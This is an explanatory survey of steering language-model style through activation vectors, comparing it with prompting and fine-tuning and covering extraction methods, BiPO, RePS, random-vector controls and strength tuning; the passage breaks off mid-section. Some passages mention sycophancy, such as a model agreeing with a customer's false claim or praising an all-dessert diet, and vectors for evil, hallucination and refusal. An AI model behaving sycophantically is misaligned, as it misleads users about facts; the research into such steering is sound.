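# Controlling the style and tone of language models through their internal representations, compared with fine-tuning and prompting

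## What style control asks for, and where a model can be changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Answers vary in style as well as subject. They may be curt or chatty, formal or slangy, one paragraph or twelve bullet points. The people who run these models usually care about style. A bank may want its assistant to be formal, and a reading tutor for children needs short, friendly sentences.

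There are three main ways to control a language model's style. Prompting puts an instruction, such as a request to be brief, into the text that the model receives. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted style, which changes the model itself. Steering alters the numbers that the model computes as it produces each word, without changing the text it receives or the trained model. Steering is much newer than prompting, and understanding it requires some idea of what those numbers are.

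### Style, content and conduct

Style is how something is said, and content is what is said. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano and Velutharambath, 2021) illustrates the difference with the witch's lines from *Macbeth*, "By the pricking of my thumbs, Something wicked this way comes". The content is a foreboding of evil, while the style is in the slant rhyme, the rhythm and the odd choice of words.

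Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant when a refund will arrive. One model answers, "Refunds reach your account within five working days." Another answers, "Thanks so much for waiting! You'll have your money back within five working days." The replies give the same facts in different tones, so they differ only in style. Now suppose the customer wrongly insists that the shop promised two days, and one of the models agrees. That is a difference in conduct, which covers what a model does, what it asserts as true and what it refuses.

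Companies that offer chatbots draw much the same line. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. A separate OpenAI help page says that changing ChatGPT's personality changes neither what it can do nor the safety rules it follows. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style may shift with the context, without anyone asking, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes its model, Claude, as more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion, with the same character and values in both. These documents state what the companies intend, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular method of style control changes only style.

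Changing the style of a reply can also change its content. OpenAI's help page shows replies at two warmth settings to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warm reply recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cool reply also mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. The difference is small, but a candidate who relied on the warm reply would know less about the employer.

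Wegmann and Nguyen's *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), a paper on measuring style, gives a reason to expect such leaks, because style and subject go together in real text. People talk formally about their professions in job interviews and informally about drinks in bars. A program that rated every text about jobs as formal could therefore do well on a test of formality. Wegmann and Nguyen guard against this with paraphrases, which change the style but keep the meaning, such as "Are you" and "r u". Anyone who collects examples of a style to build a steering vector faces the same problem.

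"Style" is also a broad term. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) covers 36 writing preferences, including formal tone, emojis, alliteration, ampersands, rhyme, short punchy sentences and screenplay layout. Most of these are style by any definition, but a few are harder to classify. For example, a preference for "sharply critical" e-mails about paper reviews would presumably change the verdict on a paper as well as the e-mail's wording.

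### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) tested style steering in Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in which each embedding is 4,096 numbers long.

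The list then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each token separately. What matters for steering is how a layer delivers its output. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in. If h₀ is the embedding of a token, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network at layer l, then

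hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The list hₗ is the model's activation for that token at that layer. The running total that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by one more matrix, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, the program picks a token, and the whole computation runs again for the next position. (Real models also rescale the activations at several points, a detail that the formula omits.)

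A model's weights are the entries of the matrices that each layer multiplies its input by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and every sentence, whereas activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so anything added stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information, by writing the negative of what they read. Their detailed analysis covers only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, but the additive stream is part of the architecture, so large models have it too. A vector added at a middle layer can therefore reach the output.

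### Three places to intervene

The next token depends on the input, the weights and the activations. An operator can change the input by prompting, the weights by fine-tuning, and the activations by steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's behaviour to movement across a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

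The easiest way to make a refund assistant warmer is to change its input. The operator writes "Reply warmly" in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Those words become tokens like any others, and attention carries information from them to each new token of the reply. The effect goes away if the operator removes the sentence. The drawback Ostermann and colleagues stress is that two instructions that mean the same thing to a person can give different results.

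Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The operator collects warm replies and trains the model to make them more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without the separate reward model that older methods needed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small matrix product added to them, which the operator can store separately. With any of these methods, the trained model needs no instruction to produce the style.

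Steering changes the activations during generation. At a chosen layer, the operator's software replaces the activation h with

h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and α is its strength. If h had three numbers instead of thousands, it might be (2, −1, 0.5), and v might be (0.5, 0, 1). At a strength of 2, the new activation would be (3, −1, 2.5). A strength of zero gives back the original model, and a negative strength pushes away from the style. In the simplest methods, v is a difference of means, the average activation over text with the style minus the average over text without it.

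The addition is simple, but its effect on the text is hard to predict. Part of αv travels along the residual stream to the end of the model, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Every layer above the point of intervention also reads the altered activation and computes something different from it. The equation doesn't describe what those later layers will do, so people who use steering have to test each vector on generated text.

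Konen and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "How is the weather?", where a vector for positive sentiment steers the model towards answering "The weather is great!" They count sentiment as a style, but by the test of the refund example, the vector has added a claim about the weather as well as a cheerful tone. Their experiments used 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, and 50 factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. The sentiment vectors shifted the answers to the subjective prompts and made no notable difference to the factual ones. This is encouraging, but the answers were measured with a sentiment analyser, which scores how positive a text is and not whether it is factually correct.

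Researchers have also tried adjusting the probabilities as the model chooses each token, and training artificial embeddings that are placed before the prompt. In practice, steering stands apart because it requires access to the model's activations, which a customer who can only send and receive text does not have. Subbiah and colleagues used a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write their prompts and questions, but steered two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Most evidence on style steering comes from open models of about that size, and it is uncertain how well it applies to the leading commercial systems, which are far larger.

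### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding the same vector, a list of numbers, to successive activations in a model often produces coherent text that is warmer or more formal. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Two vectors have the same direction when one is a positive multiple of the other.

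Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), traces the intuition back to earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Olah's note divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is composition as addition: when several concepts are present, the model represents them by the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, on which the length of a concept's vector reflects how strongly the concept is present, or perhaps how confident the model is that it is there at all. If w₁ is the direction for warmth and w₂ the direction for brevity, a passage with both would contribute

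x₁w₁ + x₂w₂

to the activation, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each.

Both claims would be convenient for style control. If concepts combine by addition, an operator with one vector for warmth and another for brevity can add them to get replies that are both warm and brief. If a concept's intensity is the length of its vector, raising α on the warmth vector makes a reply warmer without changing anything else about it.

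Neither claim is established. In his note, Olah expresses little confidence that his definitions will last, and Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports counterexamples to both claims. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only an approximate linearity that is common and stable enough to act on, not the full hypothesis. That seems right, but it means a style vector can work where the hypothesis fails, so its success at one strength is weak evidence of how it will behave at twice that strength or alongside a second vector.

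### From steering vectors to style vectors

The idea of editing a network's internal numbers is older than today's language models. Researchers working on image generators found directions in these numbers that put a smile on a face. Ostermann and colleagues recount that in 2017 others found a single unit in a text model whose value set the sentiment of its output.

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They kept the weights of a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters, 12 layers) fixed and searched, one sentence at a time, for a vector that would make the model write exactly that sentence from an empty prompt. The search used gradient descent, which reduces the error through many small adjustments. It succeeded almost perfectly when they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 and failed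 at the two ends of the network, an early sign that steering works best in the middle layers.

Subramani and colleagues also tried to change style. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and of 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, took the difference between the two averages, and added multiples of it to the vector of a new sentence. "The taste is excellent!" came back unchanged at multiples of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 it became repetitive text about a bitter taste, and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant." This is only one example, but the style did not change gradually as the multiple increased.

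*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs no search. The method, activation addition, runs two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a vector. With this vector added to its activations, a model continued the opening "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

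A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs and applied the result to chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They targeted seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model gave a friendly reply in both directions, but it called the diet a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted.

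Konen and colleagues applied the averaging method to style in 2024, with vectors for sentiment, six basic emotions, and Shakespearean versus modern English. A year later, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors. To create one, developers only have to describe a trait in plain words, and a language model writes the contrasting prompts from that description. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a counterpart to character training, in which developers shape a model's personality through its training data. Chen and colleagues checked their trait scoring against human judgment for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Subbiah and colleagues adopted the same method and equation for ampersands, alliteration and formal tone.

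## Extracting a style vector from examples

The steering vector v is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on texts with the style and on texts without it. Computing v takes a line of code, but choosing the texts is harder. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of texts have in common and leaves whatever separates them, including differences unrelated to style, so a bad choice of texts can produce a vector for something other than the style.

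### The persona-vectors pipeline

Chen and colleagues' persona-vectors method automates the choice of examples. They worked mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) also mentions experiments with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism, which are closer to style. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn applied the method to formality, empathy and other traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-parameter model, and reported the numbers for each step.

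The operator starts by describing the style in words. "Formal" might become "writes complete sentences and avoids slang and contractions". One language model will write instructions from this description, and another will grade responses against it, so an imprecise description harms both steps. If the description also mentions courtesy, the vector will probably represent courtesy as well as formality.

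A language model then writes pairs of contrasting system prompts. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs per trait. In a pair for empathy, the positive prompt includes the phrase "deep understanding" and the negative prompt includes "detachment, focusing only on facts". The negative prompt describes the opposite of empathy rather than its mere absence, so the vector runs from cold responses to empathetic ones, with the model's ordinary manner somewhere in between. This pair may also change the content of responses, since only one of the prompts mentions facts. Using several pairs with different wordings reduces the effect of such unintended differences. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality traits in Llama-3-8B, reports strong results with prompts from several language models, including small open ones.

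The model needs questions to answer under both sets of prompts, and studies choose these questions differently. Karny and colleagues used 40 situations chosen to bring out the trait, such as a close friend losing a job. Subbiah and colleagues used questions unrelated to the style, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, so that the vector would not depend on content. Situations that call for empathy make the contrast between the two prompts stronger, but the resulting vector may work only in emotional conversations. For a general style such as formality, neutral questions on many subjects seem better.

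Next, the operator runs every question under every prompt through the model they want to steer. With ten prompts and 40 questions, Karny and colleagues got 400 responses. The activations have to come from this model because different models generally arrange their activations differently.

Models do not always follow instructions, so an LLM judge checks the responses. Karny and colleagues have GPT-4.1-mini score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. They keep responses to positive prompts that score above 50 and responses to negative prompts that score below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steered short answers, also requires a coherence score of at least 50. The trait cut-offs are lenient, since a response that scores 51 counts as formal and one that scores 49 as informal. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which built vectors for 240 character traits, instead compared the scores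 within each pair and kept a trait only if enough pairs differed by at least 50 points.

For each response that remains, the software has one activation per token at every layer. Karny and colleagues average these over the tokens of the response, and then over all the responses on each side. If m⁺ₗ is the average at layer l for the positive side and m⁻ₗ the average for the negative side, the style vector for that layer is

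vₗ = m⁺ₗ − m⁻ₗ

The operator could also average over the tokens of the prompt, or take only its last token. *Persona Matters* computed all three versions and used the response average. The prompt contains the instruction, so averaging over it would put the activations for the words "be formal" directly into the vector. Averaging over the response reduces this problem but may not remove it, because attention still carries information from the instruction to each token of the response.

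The pipeline yields one vector per layer, and the operator still has to choose a layer and a strength. According to *Persona vectors*, a summary posted on a forum, it is unclear why an average over finished text should change text the model has yet to write. The researchers suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts what comes next.

### An example in three dimensions

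Suppose a model's activations have three numbers instead of thousands. At some layer, the formal responses average (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the informal ones average (1.0, 1.0, −0.5). The style vector is then

v = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) − (1.0, 1.0, −0.5) = (1, 0, 1)

The middle number is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. It might represent the subject of the questions, which both sets of responses share.

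Now the model is answering a new question, and its activation for the current token is (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). At a strength of 0.5, steering changes this to

(0.2, 0.4, 0.1) + 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.7, 0.4, 0.6)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of v is √2, or about 1.41, so this step moves the activation by about 0.71.

### Labelled text and classifiers

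Konen and colleagues use text that people have already labelled, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews, or lines of Shakespeare and their modern translations, so they need neither instructions nor pairs. They run each text through the model and record the activations. The vector for a style is the average activation over texts in that style minus the average over texts in all the other styles in the collection. Six emotions therefore require six vectors, rather than the thirty needed for a separate vector for each change from one emotion to another.

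This approach suits an operator who has many examples of a style but can't easily describe it, such as a company with an archive of letters. It also draws on real human writing, whereas prompting the model yields only its own version of formality. One drawback is that the model reads these texts rather than writing them. Konen and colleagues assume that a model adapts internally to the style of what it reads, and their steering results support this for sentiment and emotion in a seven-billion-parameter model. The larger drawback is that the texts in the two styles may also differ in subject.

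StyleVector, a method from *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), creates the missing half of each pair. The positive example is something a user wrote in response to an input, such as a request or a title. A general-purpose language model then writes a plain response to the same input, which serves as the negative example. Both texts cover similar content, so the difference between them should be mostly the user's style, but it will also include any of the user's opinions that the model left out.

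Concept activation vectors replace the subtraction with a classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, collect activations from about 100 contrasting pairs of prompts and train a logistic regression to tell the two sides apart. For an activation h, the classifier estimates the probability of the style as

P = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The steering vector is w divided by its length, and it points in the direction that raises the probability fastest. Unlike a difference of means, which treats all numbers alike, a classifier can give little weight to a number that differs on average between the two sets but also varies widely within each.

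The classifier also provides a way to set the strength separately for each input. If the operator wants a probability of at least p₀, the smallest sufficient strength is

α = (σ⁻¹(p₀) − b − w · h) / ‖w‖

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the activation already meets the target, the strength is zero, so a reply that is formal enough gets no further push.

High classifier accuracy at a layer does not show that a vector from that layer will work for steering, because a classifier only has to recognise a style, while steering has to make the model produce it. Konen and colleagues could tell positive from negative reviews almost perfectly using activations from the third layer onwards, but in their preliminary tests trained vectors steered best at layers 18 to 20.

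Zhang and colleagues also compared steering vectors made with and without filtering. The unfiltered version labels each activation by the prompt the model received, while the filtered version keeps only prompts whose responses actually show or lack the concept. On very toxic prompts, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had an average toxicity of 0.181 without steering, 0.123 with the unfiltered vector and 0.088 with the filtered one. On the base version, the unfiltered vector did better, with an average of 0.349 compared with 0.396 for the filtered one. Filtering thus helped in the model that follows instructions, which is the kind an operator would normally steer.

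The paper gives sample answers for formality. When asked to introduce a building, the model steered towards formality described the "iconic XYZ Tower", more than 100 stories tall. It described a "Sunny Skies Building" with a bright yellow exterior when steered towards informality. Both buildings are invented, and the answers differ in content as well as tone.

### Training a vector

A difference of means measures how two sets of activations differ, but not how adding the resulting vector to the model's activations changes its output. Training optimizes the vector for that effect. The operator freezes the model's weights, adds a trial vector to the activations, and measures how probable the example responses become. The operator then adjusts the vector by gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that is low when the vector has the intended effect.

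The simplest loss is the one used to train language models. It falls as the model gives more probability to each token of a response in the desired style. Preference-based losses also use responses in the wrong style.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced such a loss with bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). They criticized vectors from contrastive activation addition, which takes activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. In one test question, someone has found buried gold, and answer A is to keep it secretly. Cao and colleagues put "A" after the question, added the vector for wealth-seeking, and let the model continue, but it generated advice to act with integrity. The activation at the letter A evidently did not represent the behavior that answer A described. This objection applies less to persona vectors,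 because the model writes whole responses and a judge removes those that don't show the trait.

BiPO trains on a question with two full responses, r⁺ in the wanted style and r⁻ in the opposite one. Let p(r) be the probability of a response in the original model and pᵥ(r) its probability with the vector added. For the positive direction, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(pᵥ(r⁺)/p(r⁺)) − log(pᵥ(r⁻)/p(r⁻)) ] )

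The loss falls when the vector makes the formal response more probable than before and the informal one less probable. The constant β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. A vector of zeros leaves the model unchanged, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the vector doubles the probability of the formal response and halves that of the informal one, and β is 0.1, the loss drops to 0.626.

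This is the DPO loss, except that training adjusts the vector instead of the model's weights. The method is "bi-directional" because each training step either adds or subtracts v, chosen at random with equal probability. Steps that add v use the loss above. Steps that subtract it also swap the two responses, so that the loss falls when the informal response becomes more probable. Training therefore produces a single vector that makes the text more formal at positive strength and less formal at negative strength. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to make Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters more or less relationship-seeking, so the method is not limited to small models.

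Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO holds the vector back. Its loss compares every probability with the original model's, which keeps the steered model close to the original, while the whole point of steering is often to get text that the original would hardly ever write. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison. For positive steering it uses the score

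Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|r⁺|) log pᵥ(r⁺) − (1/|r⁻|) log pᵥ(r⁻)

and the loss −log σ(Δ⁺), where |r| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it prevents short responses from scoring well just for being short. The factor β⁺ is at least 1, and it grows when the original model finds the styled response much less probable than the plain one. Wu and colleagues also draw the strength at random from a preset list during training, so that the vector does not work at one strength only.

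In the negative direction, RePS training removes the part of the activation that points along v, rather than subtracting a multiple of v, and rewards the model for then preferring the plain response. In the three-dimensional example, the steered activation was (0.7, 0.4, 0.6), and removing its part along (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.05, 0.4, −0.05). Removing formality this way is meant to leave a neutral reply, whereas BiPO trains for the opposite of formality. To suppress a concept after training, however, Wu and colleagues apply the vector at negative strength.

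The table gives the methods' scores on AxBench, a benchmark of concepts that a model has to work into its responses, for steering with a single vector in Google's Gemma models. An LLM judge gives each response 0 to 2 points each for the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. The two largest models were tested on a different set of concepts and wrote longer responses, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

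| How the vector was made | Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

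RePS outperformed the language-modelling loss by 7 to 14 percent in the Gemma-2 models and by 1 to 3 percent in the Gemma-3 models, so most of the improvement over a difference of means comes from training the vector, more than from the choice between these two losses. At negative strength, RePS suppressed concepts better than the language-modelling loss in Gemma-3 but slightly worse in Gemma-2. Even the best vectors mostly did worse than a well-written prompt.

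Most AxBench concepts are subjects, such as terms related to apple trees, and mentioning apple trees in a reply about tax is a large departure from what the model would normally write. Making the reply warmer or more formal is a much smaller change. Staying close to the original model may therefore limit BiPO less in style control than on AxBench, although the benchmark does not test this.

Konen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, preferring averaged activations to trained vectors. This is probably because they followed Subramani and colleagues in training a separate vector for each sentence and then averaging these vectors. The training took about 150 hours for the restaurant reviews and succeeded for only 470 sentences, while recording activations took at most 8 hours for a whole dataset. BiPO and RePS train a single vector on all the examples together, and Wu and colleagues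 needed just 72 pairs per concept. Averaging activations still takes less work as a first attempt, since it doesn't require gradient descent or choosing a learning rate. If the resulting vector is too weak, the filtered responses can serve as training pairs.

### When the vector contains more than the style

Konen and colleagues took their positive-sentiment vector from restaurant reviews, and it also brought food into the model's answers. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the steered model described a "delicious breakfast", home-made lunches and a great variety of flavours at dinner. The positive and negative reviews were both about restaurants, but the praise may have dwelt on food more than the complaints did, so that food did not cancel out. Alternatively, the model may simply associate this kind of cheerfulness with eating.

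Style and subject matter mix more when the two sets of examples are about different subjects. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations on general instructions from activations on medical questions and answers. The resulting vector can encode both medical topics and the style of medical prose. To separate them, they matched each activation with its nearest counterpart in the other set and trained a small network to reconstruct the differences from a few recurring directions. They found several distinct concepts inside one vector and could remove unwanted ones. This method repairs existing vectors, but it takes far more work than choosing comparable texts at the start.

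Differences in response length are a less obvious problem. Suppose the last number in the three-dimensional example tracks response length, and the formal responses were longer than the informal ones. Then v = (1, 0, 1) pushes towards long replies as much as towards formal ones. If the responses were similar in length, the last number would cancel and the vector would be (1, 0, 0). *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of persona safety, avoids this problem by matching its 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait for length, topic and sentence structure. The persona-vectors pipeline matches only the questions. An operator using it could add a length limit to both prompts, or discard pairs whose lengths differ too much.

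The wording of instructions can leak in as well. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector for explaining things by analogy from prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". Explanations by analogy often begin with "Imagine", and the direction for that single word made up about 10 percent of the vector. At strengths above 2 the output collapsed. Xu's remedy was to subtract the part of v that lies along d, the direction that raises the score of "Imagine":

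v′ = v − ((v · d)/(d · d)) d

This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 percent, so most of it reflected something other than that word. The fix requires the operator to notice the word first, and a style may have several such words.

Changing the formula used to compute the vector does not help if the examples are at fault. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model labels statements as "contradiction" or "entailment". The researchers computed a vector by contrasting the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. The model had answered "contradiction" in nearly all the correct cases and "entailment" in the wrong ones, so the vector captured a preference for a label rather than better reasoning. Principal component analysis, another way to find the main direction of difference, had the same problem. Similarly,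 if every formal example began with "Certainly", a style vector would capture a preference for that word rather than formality.

### Held-out questions and random vectors

Two easy checks catch many of these faults. The first is to test the vector on questions that weren't used to extract it. If all the extraction questions were about job applications, the vector may work on job applications but fail on recipes, or make the model mention employers in a recipe. The second is to replace the vector with a random one of the same length. In the three-dimensional example, (0.8, 1, −0.6) is as long as (1, 0, 1) but points in a different direction. If the random vector changes the style just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model, not from the extracted direction.

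Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used a random vector in a study of disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Chat models receive each message wrapped in a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. In eight open models of up to nine billion parameters, 53 percent of answers to questions about the model itself contained a disclaimer with the template in place, compared with 36 percent without it. Maczan then took the difference of means between disclaiming and other activations at the middle layer of three models, and steered with it at a strength of 2. The table shows how often the models disclaimed with the template in place.

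| Model | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% | 25 points lower than without steering |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% | no meaningful change |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% | no meaningful change |

The random-vector control came out as hoped in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. There, the random vector lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points, while subtracting the real vector lowered it by only 10. The drop from subtraction is therefore not evidence that the real vector represents disclaiming in Qwen. Adding the real vector raised the rate by 30 points, which is better evidence because the random vector lowered it. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for the Qwen result.

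Maczan extracted the vector from answers to ten questions about the model itself and tested it on the same ten questions. Repeating each question ten times makes the percentages steadier, but it doesn't show whether the vector would work on other questions.

Xu's study of analogies used 600 concepts to extract the vector, another 100 to choose the layer and a final 300 only for testing. On these 300, steering Gemma-2-9B-IT raised the score for use of analogy from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5. An overall score that also covers fluency and relevance rose from 3.22 to 3.94, but stayed at about 3.22 with random vectors of the same length. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also uses separate prompts for extraction and evaluation, for traits that include humor and impoliteness.

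How much a random vector disturbs a model depends on the vector's length. Turner and colleagues found that in GPT-2-XL a random vector as long as their steering vector had no visible effect on the kind of text produced, while one ten times as long did. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in stories, reports that a random direction shifted results by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction shifted them by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. The paper warns that a single random direction is a limited control. It would be safer to draw ten or twenty and check whether the real vector stands out from all of them.

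A harder test shuffles the labels on the original examples, so that each group mixes formal and informal responses at random. The resulting vector comes from the same text but reflects no consistent difference in style. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this control in four models of seven and eight billion parameters, alongside random vectors of equal length and others that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text to the same degree. The real vectors, which targeted behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal, clearly outperformed all three. Raj also used separate data for extracting, choosing and testing the vectors. Gains on the data used for choosing closely predicted gains in the final test (rank correlation 0.945).

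Held-out questions and random vectors won't reveal an unwanted trait that appears wherever the style does. If the formal responses are longer on every question, a vector that encodes both formality and length will pass both checks. The operator has to measure the suspected trait directly, for instance by counting the words in steered and unsteered replies. When Xu applied the analogy vector to creative-writing prompts, the average reply grew from 49 to 57 tokens. Some growth is expected because analogies take up space. Comparing the steered replies with unsteered ones that contain as many analogies could show whether the vector also adds length separately.

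## Setting the layer and strength, and judging the result

To use a style vector, an operator has to choose a layer and a strength. If the strength is too low, the replies sound the same as before, and if it is too high, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. The useful range varies between vectors, so operators look for it by generating replies at many settings and scoring them. A language model usually does the scoring, and if its scores are inaccurate, operators may choose a poor setting.

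### Why too much strength breaks the text

During training, each layer learns to work with the activations that real text produces. Adding a large αv can create an activation unlike any of these, and the later layers may compute nothing useful from it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a second network on one billion activations so that it could move unusual ones back towards the normal range. In one example, a vector for scientific testing methods made the model keep repeating "the determination of the method for". With the correction, the model wrote a grammatical sentence on the topic. The correction also made the text more fluent at the same level of trait expression for three persona vectors in the chat version of Llama 8B. At least part of the damage therefore comes from leaving the normal range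 rather than from the trait itself.

Strong steering also weakens the influence of the prompt. Models rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so only the relative sizes of its entries matter. In the three-dimensional example, the activation was (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the style vector was (1, 0, 1), and the middle entry might represent the subject of the question. After rescaling to length 1, the middle entry is 0.87 without steering and 0.40 at a strength of 0.5. At a strength of 100 it is 0.003, and the later layers receive almost nothing but the style vector.

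*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt as the steering strength grows without limit. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "rude" and "stupid" for an impoliteness vector.

The same paper explains why a useful range exists below that point. In a simplified model, the probability of most tokens first rises and then falls as the strength increases, and tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than related ones. At moderate strengths, the model therefore favours words that fit the style but still has many to choose from. At higher strengths, a few tokens take most of the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw this rise and fall in real language models too. Their proof treats each concept as a separate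 set of words, which fits a concept such as joy better than a style such as long, flowing sentences.

They also show that steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths this loss grows with α², so doubling the strength makes it about four times as large. Some loss is unavoidable, since a model that has become warmer should be slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages. It becomes a problem when it keeps growing but the style gets no stronger. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports this pattern for fear and sadness vectors, where the emotional effect levelled off while repetition rose sharply. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together.

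The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. The vectors of Subbiah and colleagues had an average length of about 15 at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 2 at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 4 therefore moves an activation roughly seven times as far in Qwen as in Llama. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of literary register, avoids some of this confusion by stating the length of αv as a fraction of the activation's usual length. The operator still has to test each strength separately, because one direction can have different effects at different lengths, as Hewitt found.

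### A search in two stages

Subbiah and colleagues choose the layer and strength by testing layers 16 and 20, which they took from earlier work, at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At each of these ten settings, the model answers five questions drawn at random from those used to extract the vector. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression and, separately, for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, the researchers keep the one with the highest average trait expression.

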